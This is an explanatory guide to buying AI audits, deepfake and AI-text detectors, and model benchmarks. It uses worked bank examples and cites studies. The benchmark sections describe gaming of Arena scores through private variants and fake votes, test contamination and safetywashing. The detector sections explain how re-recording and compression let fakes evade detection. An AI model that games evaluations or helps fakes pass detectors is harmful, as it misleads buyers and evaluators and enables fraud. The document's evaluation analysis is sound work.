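The best evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

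Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from differences in the auditors' skills or honesty.

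The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment and central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements, which may be the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A second technician can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a company has "appropriate" AI policies. The lesson therefore applies best to AI audits that produce a result someone else can reproduce, such as an impact ratio or an error rate on fixed questions.

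A regulator or trade association could set up a similar system. If 40 banks each paid £30,000 into a fund, the fund would cover 40 audits. Repeating four audits, chosen at random, would add £120,000, or £3,000 per bank. Banks could no longer choose a specialist that already knows their systems, and might be randomly assigned an auditor with little experience of chatbots. The fund would also need staff and a list of competent auditors.

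One company can't arrange this by itself, but it can let the client that will rely on the report choose the auditor. It can pay a fixed fee, partly in advance, whatever the result. It can also buy its software and its audit separately, though it would lose any package discount. Changing auditors every few years makes each one less dependent on the company, but a new auditor will spend the first weeks learning how the systems work.

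Someone should check the auditors too. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), American accounting firms that do this work have a peer review every three years. When a reviewer suspects a problem with SOC 2 work, the AICPA's new guidance suggests comparing several reports, often about five. For a firm that issues 500 a year, that is only 1%. Comparing five reports would catch wholesale copying, which would show up in any five, but would probably miss one careless audit. Peer review doesn't cover the bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001, which answer to national accreditation bodies. New York requires its bias auditors to be independent but doesn't license them.

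### What to read before relying on a report

A reader can check most of these points in an hour. The first two take a few minutes and are enough to rule out many reports.

1. The system and version. Look for the name of the product you are buying. An ISO 42001 certificate may cover one department, and a SOC 2 report may describe a data centre but not the AI feature that runs in it.

2. The criteria. Find the sentence that states what the auditor checked. If it concerns policies and procedures, you still need a test of the model.

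3. The dates. A Type II report that covers January to March says nothing about a model the supplier installed in June.

4. The opinion and the exceptions. The opinion is in the auditor's own section near the front, and the failed tests are usually in a long table further back. A supplier can get a clean opinion with several failures in the table if the auditor thought them minor, but one of them may matter to you.

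5. The tests. Each should state what the auditor did and how many items it examined. "Inspected 25 of 310 access requests" is useful, while "reviewed the policy" shows only that a policy exists. For a bias audit, look for the number of people in each group and where the data came from.

6. The exclusions. Many SOC 2 reports leave out the supplier's own suppliers, which could include the company that runs the model. They also list controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing former employees' accounts. If you don't operate them, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for you.

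7. The auditor. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes that anyone can look up a firm's latest peer review in an AICPA database. IANS suggests asking how many clients the auditor has and whether it does business with the supplier's compliance platform. A firm with ten auditors and 600 reports a year can give each report less than four days of one person's time.

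8. The evidence behind a few controls. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and check that current evidence exists, and a customer can ask a supplier for the same thing. For a chatbot, ask for the last test of its answers, with the questions and the failures. A supplier that ran the test should be able to send it within a day or two.

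## Buying detectors of AI-made content and disinformation

Detectors examine content and accounts from outside a company, often from people trying to avoid detection, whereas audits and governance platforms examine the AI systems that the company builds or uses. The best commercial detectors catch most fakes in independent tests, but compression and re-recording can make them much less reliable, and most alarms are false when fakes are rare. A buyer therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on how something looks or sounds, and sometimes that check makes the detector unnecessary.

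### Four products under one name

Vendors use names such as "disinformation detection" and "content authenticity" for four different products.

Developers train deepfake detectors on real and fake examples to recognise the traces that generators leave in images and recordings, such as unusual patterns in the fine detail of a picture. Reality Defender sells detection for images, audio and video. Pindrop concentrates on phone calls, and GetReal also checks the people in live video meetings. A detector may flag a recording as synthetic, but this does not show who made it or why. For example, a customer who has lost their voice may phone the bank with a synthetic one. Detecting AI also does not catch every impostor, because a fraudster who is good at impressions can mimic a customer without it.

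AI-text detectors such as GPTZero estimate whether AI wrote a text. Some measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to produce likely ones. Others are classifiers trained on human and AI text. Neither kind can establish whether the text is true or whether a student broke the rules, which may allow AI help with grammar.

Companies such as Cyabra and Logically use software to find accounts that act together, for example by posting near-identical text within minutes of each other. The software also groups posts into "narratives", which are claims that many accounts repeat. It usually can't establish whether a claim is false or who runs the accounts, so volunteers who all share a campaign's slogan at noon can look a lot like a network of fake accounts.

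Provenance marks, added when content is created, can confirm where a file came from, but a missing mark proves very little.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Some fake videos, such as parodies and dubbed training films, are not disinformation, and most disinformation needs no AI. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, point out that "cheapfakes", made by cropping, splicing or ordinary photo editing, can be just as persuasive as deepfakes. If someone posts a video of an old riot and says it happened yesterday, a deepfake detector should pass it, because the video is real.

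### Who pays for detection

Banks and call centres buy detectors to prevent fraud. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely reported case in which a multinational firm lost tens of millions of dollars to fraudsters who impersonated people on a video call. Platforms use detectors to enforce their own rules, and governments use them to look for foreign disinformation campaigns. Brands use them to check whether the accounts calling for a boycott belong to real customers.

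Schools buy text detectors to find cheating. They have less financial reason than banks to insist on a low false positive rate, because a bank that wrongly blocks a customer may lose that customer, whereas most of the harm from a school's false accusation falls on the student.

The music streaming service Deezer is a good example of demand for detection results. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to a company announcement by Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, but in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

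Fraudsters use bots to play tracks and collect the royalties. An unknown song with millions of plays is easy to notice. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, says fraudsters now upload huge numbers of AI-made songs and play each one only a few thousand times.

Deezer removes AI-made tracks from its recommendations and pays no royalties on streams that it identifies as fraudulent. Both measures would be worthwhile even without publicity, but Deezer also has reasons to publicise its detector. It has licensed the detector to other music companies since January 2026, and 45% of streaming users in a survey it commissioned wanted to filter out AI-made music.

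A music detector can't show that a stream is fraudulent, so a streaming service also needs software that recognises bots. If Deezer's percentages all cover the same period, fraudulent plays of AI-made tracks are at most 85% of 3%, or about 2.6%, of all streams. That is roughly a third of the 8% of streams that are fraudulent, so a service that checked only AI-made tracks would miss most of the fraud.

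### Why most alarms about fake calls are false

Suppose Northmere Bank receives 100,000 phone calls a month, and fraudsters use a cloned voice in 100 of them. A vendor's detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls.

- Correct alarms: 95% of 100 fakes = 95
- False alarms: 2% of 99,900 genuine calls = 1,998
- Share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

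An alarm raises the chance that the caller is fake from 0.1% to 4.5%, so the caller is still probably genuine. The increase justifies asking an extra question, but not blocking the account.

A better catch rate would hardly change this. If the detector caught all 100 fakes, 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.2%, 32% would be correct, even if it still caught only 95 fakes. Buyers should therefore ask about false positives first.

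Now suppose the bank asks every flagged caller to approve the request in its mobile app. About 3% of the 1,998 genuine customers, or 60 people, can't, perhaps because they have lost their phone. Of the 95 fraudsters, 90 can't either, but five can because they control the customer's phone. Of the 150 callers who fail the check, 90 (60%) are fraudsters. The bank has stopped 90 of the 100 fakes. The detector missed five, and the app check let five through.

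A second deepfake detector is a worse choice than the app, because a bad phone line could easily cause both detectors to flag the same genuine caller. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, 69% of the alarms that both raised would be correct. If it repeated every decision of the first, the share would stay at 4.5%.

Instead of using a detector, the bank could require approval in the app whenever a caller wants to pay someone new. If 8,000 genuine callers a month want to do this, about 240 will be unable to approve the payment. That is more than the 60 in the previous example, but the rule needs no new software and also stops fraudsters who use their own voices. A bank that already has this rule may gain little from a detector, except on calls where the fraudster only wants information.

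### Tests on images and video from real use

Many vendors advertise accuracy of 98% or more. Independent tests on material that people have really shared give lower figures.

The largest such test is Chandra, Lee and colleagues' *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). The researchers collected items that people flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, either on social media or through a free checking service that journalists used. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. A tenth of the labels were reviewed, with disagreement in fewer than 10% of cases.

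Chandra and colleagues then tested free detectors and 22 commercial ones from seven vendors, including Reality Defender and Pindrop. The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Contracts prevented the researchers from saying which vendor achieved which result. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team labelled some recordings as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

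The free detectors did much worse. The researchers measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item, so guessing gives 0.5. One audio detector scored 1.00 on the data in its original publication and 0.43 on the new material. Retraining on part of the collection brought some free models close to the commercial ones, which suggests vendors' main advantage is their training data. Background music still raised the share of fakes that the retrained audio models missed by 26 percentage points.

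These results are for products as they were in December 2024. Two later tests name the vendors. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools on political images and videos from social media. In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published results for 36 detectors on 100 images they had selected for difficulty. Most were very small, no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

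| Detector | Political images: fakes caught | Political images: real ones wrongly flagged | Difficult images: fakes caught | Difficult images: real ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 188 of 199 | 4 of 32 | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| Hive | 163 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Calling everything fake | 200 of 200 | 32 of 32 | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 |

Accuracy is misleading here too, because most of the political images and videos tested were fake. Calling every image fake would be right 86% of the time, and Hive was right 84% of the time. Calling every video fake would be right 82% of the time, and all three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested on video were less accurate than that. Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos.

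Hive's AUC on the difficult images was 0.90, meaning it usually gave fakes higher scores than real images. Its result was poor because its default threshold was too high for this material, and a lower one would have caught more fakes. Customers need their own labelled examples to choose a better threshold. Lin and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can do this, because users rarely know which items are fake and the kinds of fake keep changing.

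Neither test included enough real images for a bank to work out what its false positive rate would be. Reality Defender wrongly flagged four of 32 real images, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 29%. Neural Defend, which did best on the difficult images, caught 77 of the 78 fakes that it judged but wrongly flagged three of 21 real images.

Many companies already pay for a general-purpose language model, so these models are worth including in a comparison. On the political images, GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97, slightly above Reality Defender's 0.96. But Lin and colleagues suggest that such models may benefit from looking up information online, and nobody will have published a fact-check of a fake image sent to a bank.

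### What phone lines and loudspeakers do to audio

Call centres don't receive the clean recordings that researchers often use. Phone networks and apps compress speech by discarding detail, which may include the traces a detector needs. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the effect with a simple detector based on 36 properties of the sound. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on audio that had gone through compression absent from its training data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

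Compression can also produce false alarms. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested three codecs (compression programs) that use neural networks. At low bitrates, two of them mainly increased errors on real speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a likely reason. Some developers train detectors on real speech that has passed through a codec as if it were fake, so the detectors learn to treat signs of compression as signs of fakery.

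Re-recording has the opposite effect and helps fakes pass. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of speaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. It still recognised about 98% of the real speech, but the share of fakes it caught from one voice generator fell from 100% to 59%. Adding noise to the original files had little effect, so poor sound quality alone did not explain the drop in performance. Retraining the detector on simulated room acoustics reduced the error rate to about 11%.

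Image detectors have a similar problem. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025), which comes from a company that sells identity checks, found that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly weaken detectors.

All of these audio tests used research models. Pindrop, which specialises in phone calls, may do considerably better, but a buyer would have to test it on phone calls to find out.

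### Text detectors and false accusations

Workado advertised its text detector as 98% accurate on "all types of text", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, about as good as tossing a coin. The agency said the model behind the product could classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado said it had developed the model using blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

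The FTC has since voted 3-0 to approve a final order. It bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, but buyers can usefully ask any vendor what kind of text it used to measure its advertised accuracy.

The leading products are far better than Workado's. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and its competitor Pangram on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors on 20,100 web pages from a period with little or no AI-written text. Pangram 4 flagged two pages as AI-written, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In languages other than English,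 Pangram caught only 71% of the AI-written texts.

Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two products disagreed on 118 articles, and it is not known which was right. In 108 of these cases, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human.

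A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results the customer counts as positive. GPTZero labels a text as AI, mixed or human and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only confident "AI" labels counted, but about ten times higher when "mixed" and low-confidence labels counted too. If 1,000 honest applicants each submitted four essays, a university would wrongly suspect about four applicants at a false positive rate of 0.1% per essay, and about 39 at a rate of 1%.

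The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes the best-known study of this. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American 13- and 14-year-olds, probably because people with a smaller English vocabulary write more predictable text. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

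Those detectors are now several years old. More recently, in *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors using 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each before and after correction by a professional editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%, although the same people had written the documents and AI had played almost no part.

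A rate of 100% on human writing probably reflects a badly chosen threshold, and Park and colleagues tested no commercial products, so their results do not show that GPTZero is biased. The results are still a good reason for a school to test any detector on its own students' older work, with separate results for non-native speakers. If the detector flags an essay, the teacher can ask to see earlier drafts and discuss the argument with the student, but should not penalize the student based on the score alone.

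### Influence campaigns and the collapse of Logically

AI developers find some deceptive campaigns themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). A text detector would have correctly labelled that research as human-written, but this would not have revealed the deception, which was about who controlled the centre. The Iranian campaign published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists,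 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI had evidence that no outside vendor could get. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026), *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. But a developer sees only what people do with its own models, and it decides what to publish. Cyabra and similar companies can study public posts regardless of which model or person wrote them, but they can't read the operators' private instructions.

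No public test of these products on the scale of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* seems to exist, so a buyer has to design its own. A government department could give the vendor posts from two past campaigns, one that a platform later removed as fake and one run by a real protest group. The department should choose little-known cases and withhold everything published after the first week of each campaign. A product that flags both campaigns detects coordination but doesn't distinguish deceptive campaigns from genuine ones.

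Companies that sell these products can lose their customers quickly, as the British company Logically did. Founded in 2017, it combined AI with human fact-checkers. It raised almost £30 million and won contracts with Meta and TikTok worth millions of pounds, according to BusinessCloud. Both platforms later ended the work for "commercial reasons", while Meta was abandoning independent fact-checkers. Logically laid off dozens of staff and turned to governments and companies worried about their reputations.

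In July 2025 Logically went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, and immediately sold its technology and brand to a company run by a former director and early investor. UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that the sale preserved more than 50 jobs and that the service continued for all customers. The customers were lucky, because a buyer might have wanted the technology but not their contracts. The collapse is weak evidence about how well the software worked. The platforms had paid for fact-checking partly because of public and political pressure, and they stopped paying when their policy changed. Anyone buying such a tool should ask how much of the vendor's revenue comes from its two largest customers.

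### Provenance marks and the EU's marking duty

Content Credentials are a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that supports the standard records how it made or changed a file, and adds a digital signature linked to the file's exact contents. Anyone can check who signed that version and whether the file has changed since. A signed photograph can still show a staged scene, such as actors pretending to protest. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the original record.

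A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. Google's SynthID adds one to an image, sound or text as the generator creates it. The watermark can survive some editing, but it identifies only content from generators that use SynthID.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to label the generated content in a form that software can read. EU legislators delayed this duty until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. If Northmere rents a generator to make advertisements, it should check that the labels are still there after its designers have edited and exported the files.

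The duty will make ordinary AI content easier to recognise but will do little against fraud. Deshmukh and colleagues note that provenance marks don't protect against unmarked content already in circulation or content from generators that don't take part. Lin and colleagues warn that labels may lead people to trust misleading content that has no label.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 images from readers, of which 1,000 are AI-made and 600 of those carry a mark. Checking for marks finds the 600 cheaply and with almost no false alarms. Of the 9,400 images left, 400 are AI-made, so an unmarked image has a 96% chance of being real, compared with 90% before the check. Those 400 probably include most of the images made to deceive. It makes sense to look for marks first, then spend time and money on the unmarked images the newspaper wants to publish.

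### A trial with the bank's own calls

Northmere wants to test a voice detector for its call centre. The figures in this example are invented.

The bank first collects 2,000 past calls from customers whose identity it has since confirmed. These calls have already passed through the phone network, so they are a fair test of false positives. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of this size will usually give a result between 1.4% and 2.6%. The recordings contain personal data, so the detector should run on the bank's own servers or under a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping them.

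Thirty employees then volunteer to record ten sentences each. With their consent, the bank clones their voices and makes 300 fake recordings of the same sentences. It uses four voice generators, including one released after the vendor last updated its product, and does not tell the vendor which generators it used.

The bank tests every recording, whether a clone or a volunteer's real speech, in three forms: as the original file, through a mobile phone call, and played from a loudspeaker into a phone. Müller and colleagues found that some detectors treat poor sound as a sign of a fake. Such a detector would look excellent if only the clones had gone through the loudspeaker. The bank fixes the threshold before the trial begins.

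| Form | Clones caught, of 300 | Volunteers' real speech wrongly flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 291 | 2 |
| Mobile phone call | 264 | 7 |
| Loudspeaker into a phone | 183 | 8 |

The detector also flags 44 of the 2,000 customer calls, or 2.2%. The vendor would probably present the first row, which shows 97% of clones caught and 0.7% of real speech wrongly flagged. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 calls were fake, about 13% of alarms would be correct. With the phone result for clones and the rate from customer calls, there would be 88 correct alarms and 2,198 false ones, so fewer than 4% would be correct. If the fraudsters used loudspeakers, the detector would catch only 61 of the 100 fakes.

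At three minutes for each extra check, staff would spend about 114 hours a month on those 2,286 alarms. Before accepting that workload, the bank should review last year's confirmed phone frauds. Suppose there were 40, and recordings show that six involved a cloned voice. Even a perfect detector would have caught only those six, while a rule requiring approval in the app for every new payee might have stopped 30.

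If the bank still wants the detector, the contract should let it repeat the trial every six months with newly released voice generators, and cancel if the detector catches less than an agreed share of cloned voices over the phone.

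## Buying benchmarks and evaluation tools

Public rankings can help a company decide which AI models to try, but they don't measure how often its own chatbot will make a specific mistake, such as quoting the wrong overdraft fee. To measure that, the company needs test cases based on its own work. Its staff can write several hundred in about two weeks and run them with free software. The harder tasks are deciding how many cases are enough and checking that the grader scores answers correctly, and a company that buys a product still has to do both.

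### Who pays for rankings, software and custom tests

The best-known public ranking is Arena, formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to score each model. The site is free for visitors, and Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's visitors. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall in months when developers release few models.

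Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a smaller ranking company that does the same. The company had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and roughly ten employees, and most of its revenue comes from private evaluations and data for AI developers. The developers pay for information about their models, not for a place in the public ranking. A company with a few large customers has a reason to keep them happy, but it also needs to be strict because, as Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out, a ranking that people think is for sale loses its value to everyone.

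Artificial Analysis uses fixed tests instead of votes, and combines nine of them into an "Intelligence Index". It also offers Optima, which customers use to build their own benchmarks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cyber defence index with four partners, including IBM and NVIDIA. Some of the index's tests came from partners. IBM and NVIDIA also make models, so readers have reason to check who wrote each test. Vals AI, a smaller company, ranks models on professional work such as law and finance.

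Companies such as Braintrust, Patronus AI and Promptfoo sell software that customers use to test their own applications. The customers are mainly companies that build products on AI models, so the sellers have less reason to favor any one model. Braintrust's software can rerun the tests on every proposed code change, according to Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*. New Market Pitch reports that Braintrust raised $80 million from investors in February 2026.

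Scale AI, Surge and Mercor make tests and data to order, mainly for AI developers. They recruit people to write questions and grade answers. Mercor charges $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, ten times Arena's, but developers buy much of this work to train models, so the figure is a poor measure of spending on tests. If the invented Northmere Bank hired a specialist at $100 an hour to write 400 test cases at ten minutes each, it would pay about $6,700, and someone at the bank would still need to explain its fees to the specialist.

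### The dispute over Arena's scores

Small differences between Arena scores mean very little. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings. Voters prefer a model with a 20-point lead in about 53 of 100 contests, and a model with a 100-point lead in about 64.

A developer can also improve its score by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks.

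Two copies of the same Cohere model, entered under different names to test how much luck could affect scores, received 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but a developer can exploit such noise by entering many versions. If a developer enters 27 identical copies and each score has a margin of 20 points either way, the best copy will on average score about 20 points too high.

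The two sides disagree most about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes arrive after the release.

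LMArena has the better argument about luck, but a developer's versions usually differ, and one of them may suit Arena's voters without being more useful to anyone else. New votes won't remove that advantage. With Llama 4, for example, Meta entered a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and then added the version that the public could download.

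Data from Arena can also help a developer train a model for this kind of test. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling Arena's. One trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

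Arena has changed some of its rules since then. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) marks a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, and keeps that label until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of those they abandon, although publishing them was the first change Singh and colleagues asked for.

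Dishonest voters are a separate problem. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated attacks using about 100,000 past votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes moved some models up 20 places, and 2,000 were often enough to gain two or three. Many of these votes were between two other models, where an attacker can lower a competitor's score by voting for the worse one. Entering copies of carefully chosen models or asking questions in the favoured model's best language also worked. Together, these methods could raise a model by up to 45 places.

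An attacker would need to know which models wrote the anonymous answers, and Fleisig and colleagues could often work this out from the text. But they ran their attacks on old data rather than the live site, which limits votes and checks for bots. Arena has also grown a great deal, to 82 million votes according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*, so faking 2% of them would be a large operation. Newly added models are easier targets, since Arena may list them after only 1,000 votes.

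Arena is still of some use to a bank choosing a model. A model 150 points behind the leaders is probably worse at general conversation. But the order of the top ten isn't a good reason to choose one over another, and the bank can try three of them on its own cases for very little money.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A fixed test avoids dishonest voters but loses its value over time. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of automated checks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. The first fault makes scores too high and the second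 makes them too low, so nobody can correct for both by adding or subtracting a few points.

Other tests stop being useful because most models pass them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 tests as "legacy", including one that is set in banking. Artificial Analysis' index also changes quickly. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records version 4.2 on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later, with one test replaced and another upgraded. A vendor that quotes an index score should give the version, because a score may rise between versions due to the changed tests.

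The nine current tests include FrontierCode 2.0, which comes from Cognition, a company that sells an AI programmer called Devin. Cognition grades a model's code by whether the people who maintain the project would accept it. This standard is closer to what a software company needs than automated checks are, and Cognition knows the work well. But Cognition chose the tasks, and may have chosen the kind that its own product handles. An independent company that runs the test can catch misreported scores, but it can't easily correct a slanted choice of tasks.

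Amazon published a coding test with its model Ergo in December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. The scores are more believable because Amazon's own model lost, though the comparison still suits Amazon, which is selling a cheap model. On two other coding tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo. A buyer should look for at least one result on a test that neither the seller nor its partners wrote.

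### Safety scores that measure ability

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore claim improved safety after training a larger model, without doing any extra work on safety. Scores on some other benchmarks, including tests of social bias, mostly did not follow capability.

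Those models are now more than two years old, so the correlations may have changed. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes, citing several studies, that vote-based rankings reward answers that seem helpful and do little to check whether they are correct, honest or safe.

In October 2026, Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI deviates from human values in real use, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A buyer can apply Ren and colleagues' check to this or any other safety score by ranking ten models by that score and again by general ability. If the two rankings are almost the same, the safety score adds little information.

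The overlap isn't always a problem, since a bank that wants truthful answers benefits from a more capable model whatever caused the improvement. But it is a problem when a vendor charges for a safety method and the whole improvement came from switching to a newer model. The vendor should be able to show results for the same model with and without the method.

### Writing the bank's own test

Northmere wants to know whether its chatbot will make more mistakes on a cheaper model before it switches. The figures here are invented.

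The bank starts by listing the chatbot's failures, using complaints and a few hundred past conversations. The chatbot has quoted wrong fees, promised refunds the bank doesn't give and failed to pass a fraud report to staff. It has never revealed another customer's data, but the bank adds that to the list because the damage would be so great.

Staff then write cases, each containing a customer's message, the account details the chatbot can see and the facts a correct answer must include. In one case, the customer writes, "I went £40 overdrawn on Friday and got paid on Monday. What will it cost me?" At 40p a day for three days, the answer is £1.20. The bank writes 400 cases about fees, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. Half come from a random sample of real questions, and half are deliberately awkward, such as a joint account whose fee changed last week. The failure rate on the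 awkward cases will be much higher than customers experience, so the bank reports the two halves separately.

Next the bank chooses a grader for each kind of failure. Ordinary code costs little to run and is consistent, but it can be too literal. A rule that fails any reply containing an amount other than £1.20 would reject a correct answer that also mentions the 40p daily rate. The bank therefore uses an LLM judge to check answers about fees, and gives it the correct answer. To check for data leaks, the bank creates a fake customer with an unusual surname and account number, and uses code to search the replies for either.

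The bank sets the pass mark before it sees any results. If the bank wants to be confident that the chatbot answers at least 95% of fee questions correctly, the chatbot needs to score about 97% on 400 cases, because one with a true rate of 93% could score 95% by chance.

The bank also keeps 100 cases that the engineers never see, because engineers who rewrite the chatbot's instructions until it passes the 400 cases they can see may have fixed only those cases. If the score rises on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the chatbot probably hasn't improved for customers.

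### How many cases are enough

Suppose the chatbot passes 90 of 100 cases. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100, which is 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true pass rate could be from about 84% to 96%. A second version that passes 93 of another 100 cases may be no better. The bank would need about 1,350 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 93%.

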